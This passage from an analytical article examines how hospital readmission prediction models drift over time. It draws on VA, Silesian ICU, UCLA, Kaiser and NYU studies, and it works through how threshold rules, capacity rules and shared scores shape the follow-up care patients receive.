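All three models are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients into small groups by a series of questions about their inputs, then predicts for each group the readmission rate that similar patients had in training. A random forest has no single a or b, but it can drift in the same direction as a regression because those rates all date from 2013.

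On held-out operations from 2013, the readmission model predicted nearly the right number of readmissions. Its O:E ratio was 0.976 (95% confidence interval 0.943 to 1.009), and its AUROC was 0.760. Accuracy and calibration then worsened in all three models, most of all in the readmission model. Its accuracy (the share of patients it classified correctly) and specificity (the share of patients not readmitted whom it did not flag) fell, while its sensitivity rose.

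Overestimation would produce this pattern. The team classified patients as high risk if their score was above 8.8%. If a model overstates the odds of readmission by a factor of 1.30, a patient with a true risk of 6.9% reaches that cut-off. The model then flags more patients who will be readmitted, so sensitivity rises, but it also flags many more who won't, so specificity and accuracy fall.

Still, overestimation is an inference from these results. Sicker patients would also push more scores over the cut-off, even if every score were correct, and the recorded illness of VA surgical patients did increase. Kidney failure rose from 11.5% of operations in 2013 to 14.6% in the following decade. But correct scores would have fallen with the readmission rate, so overestimation is the more likely explanation. The main article plots calibration with an index that averages the size of the errors and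 ignores their direction, but its supplement contains later O:E ratios, which would settle the question.

The fall in readmissions may partly reflect how the VA counts them. *Private sector readmissions for inpatient surgery*, which linked VA and Medicare records for patients aged 65 and over, reports that most routine VA measures leave out returns to hospitals outside the VA. When returns to any hospital were counted, 14.0% of the study's 108,265 patients were readmitted, according to U.S. Medicine. This figure isn't comparable with the 9.3% or 7.3%, because the patients were older and had inpatient surgery. Still, some returns may have moved to other hospitals and dropped out of the VA's count. A model could then overestimate the readmissions the VA records without overestimating patients' chance of being readmitted to any hospital.

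Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model, recalibrating it whenever a drift detector found that calibration had worsened. They recalibrated the readmission model six times, twice in 2014 (within a year of the training period), once each in 2017 and 2018, and twice in 2020. They recalibrated the pneumonia model four times and the mortality model twice. For readmission, recalibration returned accuracy and calibration to their original levels or better, but sensitivity fell below its starting level. Lowering inflated scores would reduce sensitivity, so the result is further indirect evidence of overestimation.

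### Race and sex in the VA results

An average can hide a drift that affects one group more than another. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients because other racial groups were too small to follow each quarter. Race was not an input to the models. Black patients had higher readmission rates, particularly from 2016 to 2020, but the readmission model's errors grew similarly for both groups. The gaps in accuracy and calibration between the groups were generally stable, with or without recalibration. The gaps in O:E ratio and calibration widened in 2023, and more years of data would be needed to show whether that change was lasting.

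The pneumonia model's accuracy and specificity, by contrast, fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibration improved results for both groups but did not close the gap.

Differences between the sexes were larger from the start. In the 2013 test data, the readmission model's sensitivity was 13.8 percentage points lower for women than for men, and its specificity was 11.4 points higher. The specificity gap then widened, which means men's specificity fell further than women's. Recalibration brought the gap back close to its original size.

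The same change in a for both sexes could have widened that gap by itself, so the widening doesn't prove that men's scores became more inaccurate than women's. When everyone's odds are too high by the same factor, the group with more patients just below the cut-off gains more false alarms. Men had higher readmission rates, so more of them were probably in that range.

The updates did less well on calibration. Recalibration helped both men and women, but men more, and in later years the gap in calibration between them tended to be larger than in the unchanged model, although this trend was not statistically significant. An adjustment fitted to all patients will mostly reflect the men, who had 91% of the operations. The study was exploratory and tested many trends without formally correcting for multiple tests, so its results for individual groups are weaker evidence than its finding of overall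 drift.

### Level drift and structural drift

If the error is mainly in the intercept, *a*, the model's ranking of patients by risk remains sound, but its predictions are generally too high or too low. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) call this level drift in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*. In structural drift, the weights change, so adjusting the intercept can't make the predictions fit again.

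Researchers can separate the two by comparing recent outcomes with the model's predicted log-odds. Pure level drift gives a calibration slope near 1 and a calibration intercept away from 0. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk.

The Silesian study has good evidence for level drift. It covers 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around southern Poland's Silesia region from 2010 to 2020, and its outcome is death in the unit. The team split the admissions into five periods of equal size and found that the link with death had changed for 22 of the 48 characteristics they tested. The odds ratio for death, comparing patients with and without the characteristic, rose from 2.58 to 4.00 for cardiac arrest and fell from 0.96 to 0.46 for cancer.

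Liberski and colleagues fitted a model with 37 characteristics to the earlier periods and tested it on the next, moving forward one period at a time. Despite the many changing links, the AUROC on the new patients was between 0.752 and 0.795, no worse overall than on the data used for fitting. Calibration slopes ranged from 0.99 to 1.19. In the last period, the intercept was −0.204, and the model predicted a death rate of 44.4%, compared with an actual rate of 40.5% (an O:E ratio of 0.91).

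Part of the explanation is that the changes in individual weights partly offset one another. Many of these changes also reflected which hospitals were taking part, since the number of units fell from 29 in the first period to 15 in the last. After the team adjusted for the unit, only 12 characteristics still had a link with death that changed over time.

The result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that a fixed model can run for ten years with only its intercept adjusted. The team refitted the weights before each test, and the last version was fitted on patients admitted up to November 2016 and tested on patients admitted no later than January 2020. The registry also kept the same definitions throughout, which avoided much of the coding change that affects a hospital's readmission model.

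The size and even the direction of the last error depend on how the team counted some patients. In the final period, 756 patients had an outcome code whose meaning nobody could confirm. The team counted them as survivors, which is reasonable because their other records list them as discharged in good condition. Excluding them would raise the death rate in that period to about 47.6%, higher than the 44.4% the model predicted for the full group.

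The results of a much larger study of a model in daily use also fit level drift. The VA's Care Assessment Needs score is a logistic regression that predicts whether a primary care patient will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, used the model's original weights to recalculate scores for more than 5 million veterans a year. The average predicted risk was 3.7% for both the 2016 and 2020 scores, but the share of patients with the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so the O:E ratio fell from about 1.0 to 0.8.

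Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. If this share had fallen in proportion to the overall rate, it would have been about 14.5%, so the lower overall rate explains nearly all of the change. Kolla and colleagues also retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted or that had the strongest effects, but the drift did not shrink, which suggests that a few outdated inputs were not the cause.

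Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift before the scores of December 2019, and they link the sudden fall that began then to the COVID-19 pandemic. But the 90-day window for those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only begun to disrupt American hospitals. Other causes may have contributed, perhaps a change in where veterans went for care or in what the VA recorded.

Level drift can also make a model underestimate risk. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, the calibration slope on newer data was almost ideal at 0.994, but the intercept was 0.283, which means patients' actual odds were about 1.3 times what the model predicted. A hospital can't assume that an ageing model overestimates risk just because the best-known examples did.

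The evidence specific to readmission is thinner and more mixed. *Validation of Risk Prediction Models to Inform Clinical Decisions* tested a model of death or unplanned readmission after kidney injury in a different population from the one used to develop it. The model predicted too many events, but its weights changed little when the researchers refitted it. This is a level error, although it arose from a difference between places rather than a change over time.

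*Development and Temporal Validation of a Discharge-Based Administrative Data Risk Model* evaluated a model of 30-day unplanned readmission after surgery for endometrial cancer. In 2020 and 2021, its predictions were slightly too low for low-risk patients and slightly too high for high-risk patients. This pattern would be expected if the true weights had shrunk. In 2022, the model slightly overestimated risk overall. The AUROC was 0.708 in the first period and 0.713 in the second, so it did not reflect the change in the form of the error. Lowering every prediction would have helped in 2022, but it would have made the predictions for low-risk patients worse in 2020 and 2021.

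## What a wrong score does at discharge

A wrong score affects a patient only if it changes a decision. That depends on the rule a hospital uses to turn scores into follow-up care, so two hospitals with the same faulty model can treat their patients quite differently.

### Threshold rules and capacity rules

Under a threshold rule, the hospital gives the service to every patient whose score exceeds a fixed value. Under a capacity rule, the hospital has a fixed number of places and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, so only the order of the scores matters.

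This example uses 1,000 invented patients and a hospital that follows up with everyone who scores above 20%. The table shows the patients' scores if the model is correct, if it overstates everyone's odds of readmission by a factor of 1.30 (roughly the VA surgical estimate), and if it understates them by the same factor.

| True risk | Patients | Correct score | Odds too high | Odds too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
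| 5% | 400 | 5% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 300 | 10% | 12.6% | 7.9% |
| 18% | 150 | 18% | 22.2% | 14.4% |
| 22% | 100 | 22% | 26.8% | 17.8% |
| 36% | 50 | 36% | 42.2% | 30.2% |
| Patients above 20% | | 150 | 300 | 50 |

Without follow-up, 117 of these patients would return. The correct model flags 150 patients, including 40 of the 117. The model that overestimates risk flags 300, and the one that underestimates it flags 50. If the hospital instead used a capacity rule, giving 150 follow-up places to the patients with the highest scores, the same 150 people would get them in all three cases, because the error doesn't change the order of the patients.

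Under the threshold rule, the overestimate mostly takes up extra staff time, and the extra 150 patients get some help. But if the staff can't make 300 sets of calls, someone has to choose among the flagged patients, perhaps by who answers the phone. The hospital then has an unplanned capacity rule that may not follow risk at all. The underestimate is harder to notice because the 100 patients at 22% risk look like low-risk patients.

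Duke's quarterly review made its fixed cut-off work partly like a capacity rule. If every score rose gradually, the list would grow until the next review, when the working group could raise the cut-off. A review like that can offset a uniform error even if nobody realises the model is wrong.

Some decisions use the risk value directly. *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* uses each patient's predicted risk in a cost-benefit model to recommend whether to offer that patient a programme. Suppose a programme costs $300 per patient and prevents one readmission in five, and a readmission costs $10,000. The programme pays for itself above a risk of 15%. If the model overstates the odds by a factor of 1.30, a patient with a true risk of 12% scores just above 15%, and the hospital spends $300 to save an average of $240.

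### A correct total with the wrong patients first

A capacity rule protects against a uniform error, but not against one that changes how patients rank by risk. In this invented example, a drifted model overestimates risk for group A and underestimates it for group B.

| Group | Patients | True risk | Patients who return | Drifted score | Expected to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 10% | 60 | 15% | 90 |
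| B | 400 | 20% | 80 | 12.5% | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 14% | 140 | 14% | 140 |

The model predicts 140 readmissions and, without follow-up, 140 occur, so the O:E ratio is 1.00. But suppose the hospital has 400 follow-up places. With the drifted scores, they all go to group A instead of group B, whose patients have twice the risk. If follow-up prevents one readmission in five, the 400 places prevent 8 readmissions instead of the 16 they would prevent with correct scores.

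The AUROC does show the problem here. There are 120,400 pairs of one returning and one non-returning patient. Correct scores rank the returning patient higher in 43,200 of these pairs and tie in 58,000, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. The drifted scores rank the returning patient higher in only 19,200, with the same number of ties, so the AUROC falls to 0.40.

Group B also misses out on follow-up under a threshold rule. At a cut-off of 18%, the correct model flags all 400 patients in group B and the drifted model flags nobody. At 14%, the drifted model flags all of group A, so the hospital follows up 600 people to prevent 12 readmissions when it could have followed up 400 to prevent 16.

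A complete reversal like this is extreme, and the AUROC held fairly steady in most of the long-term studies described earlier. But a milder version could plausibly occur if fuller coding raised the scores of patients the hospital knows well, while missing outside records lowered the scores of patients who used to go elsewhere.

### Limited places at UCLA

The value of a better ranking depends on how scarce the places are. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, estimated this using 19,331 surgical admissions to UCLA's Ronald Reagan Medical Center in 2017 and 2018. Of these, 969 (5.0%) led to a readmission through the emergency department within 30 days.

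The simulation replays the admissions day by day. On each working day, one clinician sees the eight highest-scoring patients who are available and haven't already been seen. The team tried three weekly schedules and four models: two regressions developed at UCLA, one with blood tests and one without, and two point scores, LACE and HOSPITAL. The table shows how many of the clinician's patients later returned.

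| Model | AUROC | Mondays only | Mondays and Wednesdays | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, with blood tests | 0.854 | 258 | 423 | 672 |
| UCLA, without blood tests | 0.728 | 155 | 263 | 502 |
| LACE | 0.737 | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | 86 | 173 | 437 |

When the clinician sees patients only on Mondays, the total is about 860 with either UCLA model, and the version with blood tests finds 66% more of the patients who will return. On the five-day schedule, the clinician sees about 4,200 patients and the advantage shrinks to 34%. *Beyond predictive metrics*, a plain-language account of the study, notes that if the clinician could see everyone, any two models would give the same result.

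A uniform error in the scores would leave every number in the table unchanged, because the clinician uses only the order of the scores. Less accurate ranking would probably do the most harm where the fewest places are available. The study compared different models rather than following one model over time, so it gives only a rough idea of how much harm drift might do.

The AUROC also does not measure the effect of timing. LACE has a slightly higher AUROC than the UCLA model without blood tests, yet on the Monday schedule it finds 91 returning patients, compared with 155 for the UCLA model. LACE needs the final length of stay, so the clinician can choose only among patients leaving that day. The UCLA model produces a score as soon as surgery is over.

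Mišić and colleagues assumed that a visit prevents 10% of the readmissions that would otherwise occur. On that assumption, the Monday clinician would prevent about 26 readmissions with the best model and 9 with HOSPITAL, for net savings of about $302,000 and $53,000 over the whole simulation. If a visit prevented 5%, LACE and HOSPITAL would lose money on all three schedules.

The 10% reduction is a cautious guess, below the 18% average in a meta-analysis the team cites. No clinician at UCLA was doing this job. The simulation also applies the same 10% to every patient, so its riskiest patients always gain the most, which may not be true of real patients.

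### What follow-up prevented at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, which insures its members and runs its own hospitals, provides a much better test. Between January 2016 and May 2017, its 21 hospitals in Northern California adopted the Transitions Program. At 6 a.m. on the planned day of discharge, a logistic regression with five inputs estimates each patient's risk of readmission or death within 30 days. A patient at 25% or more gets a call within 48 hours, help arranging a doctor's visit, and weekly calls for a month. At 45% or more, the plan calls for more frequent contact. Like Duke, Kaiser chose both cut-offs to suit the available staff, but Kaiser applied them as a threshold rule.

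*Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) examined about 1.5 million hospital stays from 2010 to 2018. It compared the change in readmissions among patients above the 25% cut-off with the change among those below it. The programme was associated with a fall of 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1) from an estimated 26.9%. That is about one readmission in eleven, or one for every 40 patients assigned to the programme. The programme was not associated with fewer deaths overall.

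The team also compared patients just above the cut-off with patients just below it, and found a difference of 2.7 points. This number is more useful for drift, because a uniform error under a threshold rule changes care only for patients near the cut-off. If Kaiser's model understated everyone's odds by a factor of 1.30, patients with a true risk between 25% and about 30% would be left off the list. For every 1,000 of them, the programme would prevent about 27 fewer readmissions, assuming that the effect measured at 25% holds up to 30%.

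These estimates come from an observational study, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. But in the period with tracking data, case managers enrolled only 35.7% of the patients flagged for the programme. After adjusting for this, Marafino and colleagues estimated a reduction of 3.8 points near the cut-off.

Clinicians could also add patients whose scores were too low, for instance because they knew someone was homeless. They did this for 2,924 of 221,400 low-risk discharges (1.3%). This gives some protection against underestimates, but only when a clinician notices the patient.

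Kaiser's model overestimated risk for patients who scored above 40%. This probably made little difference to their care, because most of them would have been above the 25% cut-off even without the error. The error could have moved some into the high-risk group, but enrolled patients there averaged 5.8 contacts, compared with 5.6 in the medium-risk group.

### Whether the riskiest patients benefit most

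Kaiser's results give some reason to doubt that the riskiest patients gain the most. Among patients with risk scores of 45% or more, the programme had no statistically significant association with readmission (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.06). Patients just above the 45% cut-off did only slightly better than those just below it, but this comparison is weak evidence because both groups were in the programme and got nearly the same number of contacts.

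The results of a randomised trial in Singapore are consistent with this. *Transitional care for the highest risk patients* tested follow-up by a multidisciplinary team and an early clinic visit in 840 people who had a LACE score of at least 10 and had already returned to hospital at least twice in 90 days. The programme did not significantly reduce readmissions. These patients may need more help than a programme that starts after discharge can offer.

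Risk may not be the whole explanation, since some programmes don't seem to work well for anyone. *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure* (Baecker, Meyers and colleagues, 2020) studied 26,128 patients in Kaiser's Southern California region. The programme as a whole was not associated with fewer readmissions, and neither were home visits within two days or case managers' calls. A clinic visit within seven days had a marginal association.

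In *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate the programme's benefit for each patient in Northern California. They used a causal forest, which sorts patients into small groups with similar records and, within each group, compares outcomes between those who were in the programme and those who weren't. The estimated benefit was largest for patients with a predicted risk of roughly 15% to 35%, and shrank towards zero at higher risks.

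The team then estimated what would happen if Kaiser chose patients by predicted benefit. The existing rule prevented an estimated 1,246 readmissions a year with 39,985 interventions. Treating the 20% of patients with the largest predicted benefit at each level of risk would prevent 2,478 with almost the same number of interventions. The paper's headline claim of "nearly four times as many" readmissions prevented refers to a larger plan, which would prevent 4,458 but need 102,534 interventions.

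Even the predicted doubling seems too high. Patients with a risk below 25% had not been assigned to the programme, so the method had to infer their benefit from higher-risk patients who resembled them in other ways. The 2,478 is also a sum of predictions, and choosing the patients with the largest predictions tends to select overestimates.

Kaiser later tested the idea in a randomised trial, reported in *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Marafino, Plimier and colleagues, 2025). The trial used a predicted-benefit score to offer the programme to lower-risk patients. Among 9,959 patients in 2022, 7.7% of those offered it were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 8.2% of those who had usual care. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, the programme would prevent about one readmission for every 200 such patients,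 compared with one for every 16 in the earlier estimate, which also included higher-risk patients. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio did fall significantly, but the fall began before randomisation, so it is weak evidence that the programme worked.

Evidence from outside hospitals is more favourable to this approach. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* followed people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, as care managers contacted them. People the programme prioritised by predicted benefit had meaningfully fewer acute care visits than those it prioritised by predicted risk. But this was a cohort study rather than a randomised trial, and it looked at care management in general, not readmission.

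So it is doubtful that the riskiest patients benefit most, but no trial has shown that hospitals can reliably identify the patients who would benefit more. The harm from a wrong ranking depends on how much each group benefits. In the two-group example, giving the places to group A halved the number of readmissions prevented because follow-up worked equally well in both groups. If follow-up prevented one readmission in five in group A but only one in ten in group B, the 400 places would prevent 8 readmissions whichever group received them, and the drift would cause no extra readmissions.

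### When the score sets the day of discharge

A hospital can also use readmission risk to decide when a patient leaves. This matters for drift because the hospital only learns how patients fare after the length of stay they had. If everyone with a certain condition leaves on day five, the records don't show how those patients would have fared if they had left on day three or seven.

*Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (Liu, Schechtman and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a simulated ward. Each extra day in hospital lowers a patient's risk of readmission, but a fuller ward costs more to run. In the simplest version, the hospital uses a logistic regression on length of stay and retrains it every 60 days on the patients it has discharged.

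The ward sends patients home once their predicted risk falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose the true risk is 70% after one day and 30% after eight, the longest stay allowed. If the threshold is 30%, everyone stays for eight days. The retrained model can learn the risk on day eight, but not how much each day in hospital helps, because its data include no shorter stays.

The alternative is a "discharge-up-to" rule. Each day the hospital sets a target for how many patients should remain, then sends patients home, starting with those who would gain least from staying, until it reaches that number. Some patients therefore leave earlier on crowded days than similar patients can on quiet days, so the model's data include outcomes across the whole range of lengths of stay.

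Liu and colleagues prove that, if arrivals vary randomly and certain conditions hold, every length of stay has some chance of occurring. A large enough burst of arrivals can force out a patient on any day, and a day without arrivals lets everyone stay. If the model also has the right mathematical form, retraining will eventually recover the true risks, however biased the first model was. This can fail when arrivals are perfectly steady, because the ward may keep sending one group home on the same day and never learn that a longer stay would have helped.

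After 50 rounds of retraining in the simplest version, the typical error in predicted risk was 8.3 percentage points with a 30% threshold, 1.2 points with a 50% threshold, and 0.6 to 1.9 points under the discharge-up-to rule. A fixed threshold is a problem mainly when it confines discharges to a narrow range of days.

The team also ran a more realistic simulation based on 17,947 patients from an Indiana hospital, starting with a model built to underestimate Black patients' risk. The typical error was 9.2 points under the discharge-up-to rule, 24% lower than the 12.1 points under the best fixed threshold. The paper also gives figures of 32% to 34%, which seem to come from dividing the improvement by the smaller error. Predictions improved for both Black and White patients, but the gap in error between them did not significantly shrink.

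The true risks never change in these simulations, even though 50 rounds of 60 days add up to more than eight years. In a real hospital, some of the older data would make the model less accurate by then. Crowding in the simulated ward also affects when patients leave but not how well staff prepare them. If staff on a busy ward skip the medicine review or the follow-up booking, more of the patients they send home early will return, and the model will attribute those extra returns to the short stay.

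## How errors add up or cancel in later care

The heart failure patient at Duke had a score of 24, above the cut-off of 21, so the colour beside her name was red. Suppose the model drifts until it understates everyone's odds of readmission by a factor of 1.30. If a score of 24 means a 24% risk, the drifted model gives her about 19.5, and the colour changes to yellow even though she is just as ill. How much this harms her depends on how many later decisions are based on the colour rather than on someone examining her.

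### Who decides after the score

The table shows her care under an arrangement much like the one Duke planned. Hospitals divide the work differently, but many have some version of each step.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they start from | What could correct a wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination after hospital | Doctor, case manager, therapists and family, often with the insurer's approval | The score, their own assessments, sometimes another prediction | A therapist who watches her walk |
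| Home nursing | The case manager, who refers her to a nursing service | The score, or a discussion that it prompted | The nurse's first visit, if she gets one |
| Follow-up call | A call centre | A list of flagged patients | Her answers, if she is on the list |
| Early clinic visit | The hospital team, which books it | The score, or a standard plan for flagged patients | The clinic doctor's examination and tests |
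| Care management in later months | Nurses at a clinic or health plan | Often a different score, calculated from some of the same records | New symptoms, or a call from her family |

The call centre works from a list of patients and does not see the risk scores used to choose them. If a patient is missing from the list, the callers have no reason to ask why.

Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates. A nurse who visits a patient whose score is too high can see that he is doing well and stop the visits early. If a patient's score is too low, no nurse visits, so nobody is there to notice the mistake.

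Even at the start of the chain, the score may have less influence than the table suggests. At Sperber and colleagues' Duke workshops, one doctor said the score was meant for case managers and trainees, who did not make the main decisions. Another said that busy doctors have time only for scores that change a decision at that moment. A physical therapist wanted to know what contributed to a patient's score. Without knowing this, a therapist can hardly tell a healthy patient from one whose earlier admissions are missing from the record.

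When a red flag led staff to ask extra questions, they also learned facts outside the record. A case manager described finding patients who had no insurance and couldn't get their medicines. Sperber and colleagues do not list insurance among the kinds of input to the score. A patient wrongly marked yellow could therefore lose both the extra services and the questions that might have shown she needed them. The case managers' habit of asking without the flag gives some protection against later drift, but they had learned from the score whom to ask, so their judgement was not fully independent of it.

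The Duke team also built a simulation from the workshops. It calculates the share of red alerts that staff use by multiplying the share of staff with training by the share of discharges at which they pay attention to the score. If both shares are one half, staff use a quarter of the alerts. At that rate, if drift lowered the share of high-risk patients the model flags from 70% to 60%, the share whose flags staff act on would fall from 17.5% to 15%. That is a loss of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 10 if staff acted on every flag. A hospital that mostly ignores its score is partly protected from drift, but it also gets little benefit when the score is right.

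In the simulation, the hospital loses interest in the score as its readmission rate approaches Medicare's goal. A falling readmission rate can also make an old model overestimate risk, so a hospital might pay least attention to its model just as the scores become less accurate. This is a guess based on the simulation's logic. The team chose the simulation's settings to test whether the workshop accounts were consistent with each other, and did not calibrate them to Duke's readmissions.

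### Three services and one score

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 25% risk of readmission, and three services (home nursing, a follow-up call and an early clinic visit) each miss 30% of them. If the services make their mistakes independently, 2.7% of the patients (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get no service. If all three use the same score, they miss the same people, and 30% get no service.

If drift raises the miss rate to 40%, independent decisions leave 6.4% of patients with none of the three services, while a single score leaves 40% with none. In the table, each service a patient gets also cuts the remaining risk by an assumed tenth, so all three lower a 25% risk to 25% × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 18%.

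| Services received | Risk afterwards | Independent, 30% missed | One score, 30% missed | Independent, 40% missed | One score, 40% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 2.7% | 30% | 6.4% | 40% |
| One | 22.5% | 18.9% | 0% | 28.8% | 0% |
| Two | 20.3% | 44.1% | 0% | 43.2% | 0% |
| Three | 18.2% | 34.3% | 70% | 21.6% | 60% |

The average patient gets 2.1 services before the drift and 1.8 after it, whether the services share one score or use separate scores. A hospital that counted only calls and visits would see no difference between the two arrangements.

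Sharing a score barely changes the total number of readmissions either. Before the drift, about 201 of the 1,000 patients return if the services decide independently and 203 if they share a score. After the drift, the numbers are 208 and 209. Sharing a score leaves some patients with no services but increases the number who get all three, and the gains nearly offset the losses. On these assumptions, it mainly changes who is left without help.

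The result changes if the services do much the same job. Perhaps the benefit comes from having someone competent speak to the patient in the first week and notice that she is gaining weight from retained fluid. Suppose that any one service lowers her risk to 18.225%, as all three together did above, and the other two add nothing.

| Readmissions per 1,000 patients | 30% missed | 40% missed |
|---|---|---|
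| Each service adds a benefit, independent decisions | 201 | 208 |
| Each service adds a benefit, one score | 203 | 209 |
| One service is enough, independent decisions | 184 | 187 |
| One service is enough, one score | 203 | 209 |

If one service is enough, independent decisions prevent about 19 more readmissions than a shared score does before the drift, and about 23 more after it. Drift adds only two or three readmissions when decisions are independent, but about seven when they share a score. So the harm from a shared score depends heavily on whether the services overlap.

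The assumed benefits are probably too high. Kaiser's whole programme in Northern California prevented about one readmission in eleven, which would lower a 25% risk only to about 22.7%. If the three services together achieve no more than that, missing them raises a patient's risk by about 2 percentage points, rather than the assumed 7.

These figures come from arithmetic and don't measure harm. The VA surgical study followed a drifting readmission model for ten years, but it applied the model to past records, so the scores didn't change anyone's care. The Kaiser studies measured the effect of follow-up but not how much of that benefit patients lost as a model aged. The Duke workshops looked at how staff used a score and did not measure patient outcomes. None of this research traced how a drifted readmission score affected patients' later services and outcomes. A study of this would have to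 identify the patients whom the drifted score left out, record which services they still received and count how many returned to the hospital.

### Why a shared error does not average out

Suppose several clinicians each estimate the same patient's risk. Each estimate can be written as:

estimate = true risk + shared error + individual error

The shared error comes from something they all use, such as the score. The individual errors come from their own judgements, and some are too high while others are too low. If the shared error is B, the typical individual error is s and there are n clinicians, the typical error of their average is:

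√(B² + s²/n)

Averaging more clinicians' estimates reduces the effect of their individual errors, but not of an error they all share. If each clinician is typically off by 6 percentage points and they share no error, the average of three estimates is typically off by about 3.5 points. If they also all start from a score that is 5 points too low, one clinician is typically off by 7.8 points, the average of three by 6.1, and the average of 30 by 5.1.

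One hospital service can make up for another's mistake, even though they don't literally average their estimates. If a case manager overlooks a patient on a busy afternoon, the clinic may still call her in, because its staff weren't under the same pressure. But if both rely on a score that is too low, the clinic will probably overlook her for the same reason.

Using a different model at each step doesn't necessarily remove a shared error. If a hospital lacks records of a patient's admissions elsewhere, two models that count admissions may both underestimate her risk. Their agreement could reassure staff even though it adds little information.

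### When later care corrects the error

A nurse's own assessment can correct a low score if the nurse meets the patient and doesn't take the score as a starting point. Suppose a ward nurse assesses everyone before discharge and catches half of the high-risk patients whom the shared score misses. The proportion of high-risk patients who get nothing then falls from 30% to 15% before drift, and from 40% to 20% after it. With the assessment, drift therefore adds 5 percentage points instead of 10.

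A nurse's review would help less if the nurse tended to overlook the same patients as the model. A quiet patient with few recorded illnesses may seem low-risk to both. Kaiser's clinicians added patients to the programme in 1.3% of low-risk discharges, but that number doesn't show how many others they should have added.

Clinicians also make mistakes. *Standard-of-care vs. machine learning-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients* found that the usual discharge decisions for older surgical patients matched experts' recommendations 73% of the time, while a machine-learning model's recommendations matched them 82% of the time. Of the patients the model recommended sending home, the experts would have sent about one in six (16%) somewhere else. The study tested the model's predictions, not its use on a working ward, but its results suggest that a human check can be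 quite unreliable and that a model can sometimes do better. A human check is still useful if clinicians make their mistakes on different patients than the model does.

New symptoms can prompt care that makes up for the error, even if no one reviews the score. Our heart failure patient may notice swollen ankles on day four and ring her clinic. If the clinic adjusts her medicines in time, the low score may do her no harm. If she waits until she can't breathe and goes to the emergency department, she gets care only through the readmission that the services were supposed to prevent. The readmission also raises her future scores, but that helps her only on her next stay.

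Errors at two steps can also cancel. A patient's readmission score may be too low to qualify her for the home nursing she needs, while another tool overstates her need for a nursing facility. She goes to the facility, where nurses check her every day, so for now she doesn't need the home visits. But the errors cancel only if they affect the same patient. Suppose one step wrongly withholds a service from 20 of 100 patients and another wrongly gives a substitute to 20. If the errors are unrelated, only about four patients are in both groups. The total amount of care looks right, but about 16 patients go without care they need and about 16 others get care they don't need.

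### Predicting who needs a nursing facility

A system developed at NYU Langone Health in New York adds a prediction of this kind to the chain by estimating which patients will leave hospital for a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation. According to NYU Langone Health's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress*, one AI model condenses the doctor's admission note into a summary of seven risk factors, including the patient's living situation and ability to manage daily tasks. Another model uses that summary to predict where the patient will go.

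NYU Langone Health reports that the team trained nine language models on notes from 3,000 patients and tested them on another 1,000. The best was 88% accurate, but only about 15% of NYU's inpatients go to a nursing facility. If the test patients did so at the same rate, predicting "home" for everyone would have been 85% accurate. Sensitivity and positive predictive value would better show how many patients the tool would miss or misdirect.

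The prediction could still be a useful check on a readmission score, because it uses different information. Epic's readmission model relies on coded fields, while the NYU model uses doctors' notes. A note may mention an admission at another hospital that is missing from the coded record. A change to diagnosis codes or to the template for admission notes could also disrupt one model without affecting the other.

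The tool was trained to predict where patients went, which is not always where they should have gone. If an insurer refused to cover a nursing facility and the patient went home, the training data record her the same way as a patient who never needed one. A model trained on enough such cases could predict low need for patients similar to those whom insurers refused. If staff used a readmission score to choose the destination, the tool could also have learned that score's errors.

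The team also asked nurse case managers to judge the summaries without seeing the predictions. Nurses were 13.5 times more likely to flag a patient as needing nursing care if the model had given that patient a high-risk score. This is good evidence that the summaries contain useful information, but weaker evidence that nurses would correct the model on a ward, because they read the same summaries that the model used. If a summary omitted the stairs to a patient's flat, neither the nurse's judgment nor the model's prediction would account for them.

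NYU now offers the tool in Epic for internal medicine patients. Each prediction expires after five days so that staff don't rely on old information. This helps when a patient's condition changes during her stay, but not when the model itself is outdated, because a new prediction can be just as wrong. William Small, who led the study, hopes to run a randomised trial that shows the prediction for some patients and hides it for others, which could help measure how much it changes doctors' decisions.

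### When the insurer decides

The hospital's choice of a nursing facility may not be final. Medicare Advantage plans can require prior authorization, so the insurer must approve the care before it will pay. The insurer can therefore undo a hospital's correct decision without seeing the readmission score.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 Medicare Advantage organizations. In June 2024, these organizations denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the organizations reversed 95% of those they appealed. For every 1,000 requests, that is 120 denials, about 22 appeals and 21 reversals, so about 99 denials stood.

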